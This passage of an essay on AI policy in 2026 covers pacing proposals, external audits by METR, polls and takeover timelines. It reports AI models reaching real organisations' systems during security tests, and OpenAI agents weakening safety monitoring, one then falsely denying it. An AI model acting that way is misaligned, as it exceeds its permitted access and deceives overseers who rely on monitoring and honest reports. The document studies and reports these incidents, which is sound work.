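Federal policy tightened as AI grew stronger, as Barnett had expected, but only after almost a year and a half without the earlier requirements. The new policy also looks like the badly designed regulation he feared. The classified test measures skill at cyberattacks, a real danger but a different one from deception.

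### The warning shots of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. The company examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), and judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

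Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some relevant records, and the company discovered the fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. The incident had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, found nothing else as serious, and told all the affected organisations.

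Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests, and has since changed that practice.

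Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Four days later the company described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. In mid-November OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups, including METR, assess its work from inside the company. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. It is unclear how much the incidents prompted these agreements, because Anthropic had made a similar arrangement with METR a month earlier.

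People have remembered these incidents longer than they remember an oil spill. The incidents led to lawsuits, a brief by the UN's scientific panel, and better testing and disclosure. But most of the changes concern how people test and monitor AI systems. By the end of November, no incident had led to a binding American limit on what companies may train, and companies were still building stronger models.

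### What six weeks buys

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is also the starting point of the race models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

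On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

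The AI Futures Project disagreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He proposed that the law require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated what such waiting periods would achieve if companies kept to them throughout takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates this.

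| Delay to | 14-day wait | 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that a waiting period does less than one might expect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

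Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei was offering to slow to 85, but the driver needs to stop. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause now and use the time to negotiate an international agreement with China.

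Counting days is a harsh way to judge the six-week delay, since its main purpose was to improve security and alignment. The forecasts don't measure how much safer the delay will make the next model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That may matter more than the delay, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

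Anthropic's position on regulation has been less consistent. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company's leaked draft of a federal bill was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

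OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to train models past a fixed level on certain measurements until they can understand and monitor AI better. One of the measurements is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought such a limit would help but that companies could game it, because a model can become very capable without scoring well on the chosen measure.

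### What METR could and could not confirm

Company restraint is easier to trust if outsiders can check it. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely, as of July, to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

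This reassurance is weak because it stops being valid as models improve. The review was also limited because METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR has since had much better access, with six of its staff able to use Anthropic's systems almost as employees do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Such a threshold gives people little extra time if they are still arguing months later about whether a model has crossed it.

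Readers cannot settle the argument for themselves because they lack much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

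### Public opinion

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", so the partisan split that Wei Dai predicted has not appeared among voters on this question. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

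Polls like these make it somewhat safer for politicians to act, but they do not show how many people would change their vote over AI. The secrecy of the federal framework adds to the problem that Gilens and colleagues' findings suggest, because voters can hardly reward or punish politicians for a policy whose terms nobody has published. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing as Washington prepared for a change in the balance of power after the November elections.

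### Where the response stands

The five steps in using a warning show where the response to AI has got to by December 2026.

| Step | What people have done | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Companies search their records and publish incidents; METR works inside Anthropic | Anthropic missed one incident for seven months; reviewers doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk |
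| Believe | Company heads, many of their employees and most of the American public want slower development | Experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI |
| Decide | Biden's order, the EU AI Act, California's law, Trump's order | An American requirement to test for deception; any international agreement to slow down |
| Carry out | Washington restricted two companies' models; Anthropic postponed a training run | Published federal standards; delays longer than a few weeks |
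| Sustain | California's law and the EU's rules for powerful models remain in force | Biden's order lasted less than 15 months; company promises are voluntary |

People noticed and believed the warnings about AI unusually early, partly because AI companies issued many of them. The weakest parts of the response have been deciding on measures that would cost the companies a lot and keeping any measure in place. Barnett was right that people would pay attention, but wrong to expect rules to tighten steadily. His forecast about deception covers another eight years.

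Whether the remaining steps are moving fast enough depends on how much time is left. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff, warned in November 2026 that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Others disagree, including Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, who does not see the cause for concern and expects AI simply to keep progressing.

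California took a year to replace a vetoed AI bill with a weaker one, and the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act. If Christiano is right, new laws like these would come too late. Only emergency orders and the companies' own decisions could take effect in time, and those are the easiest measures to reverse.
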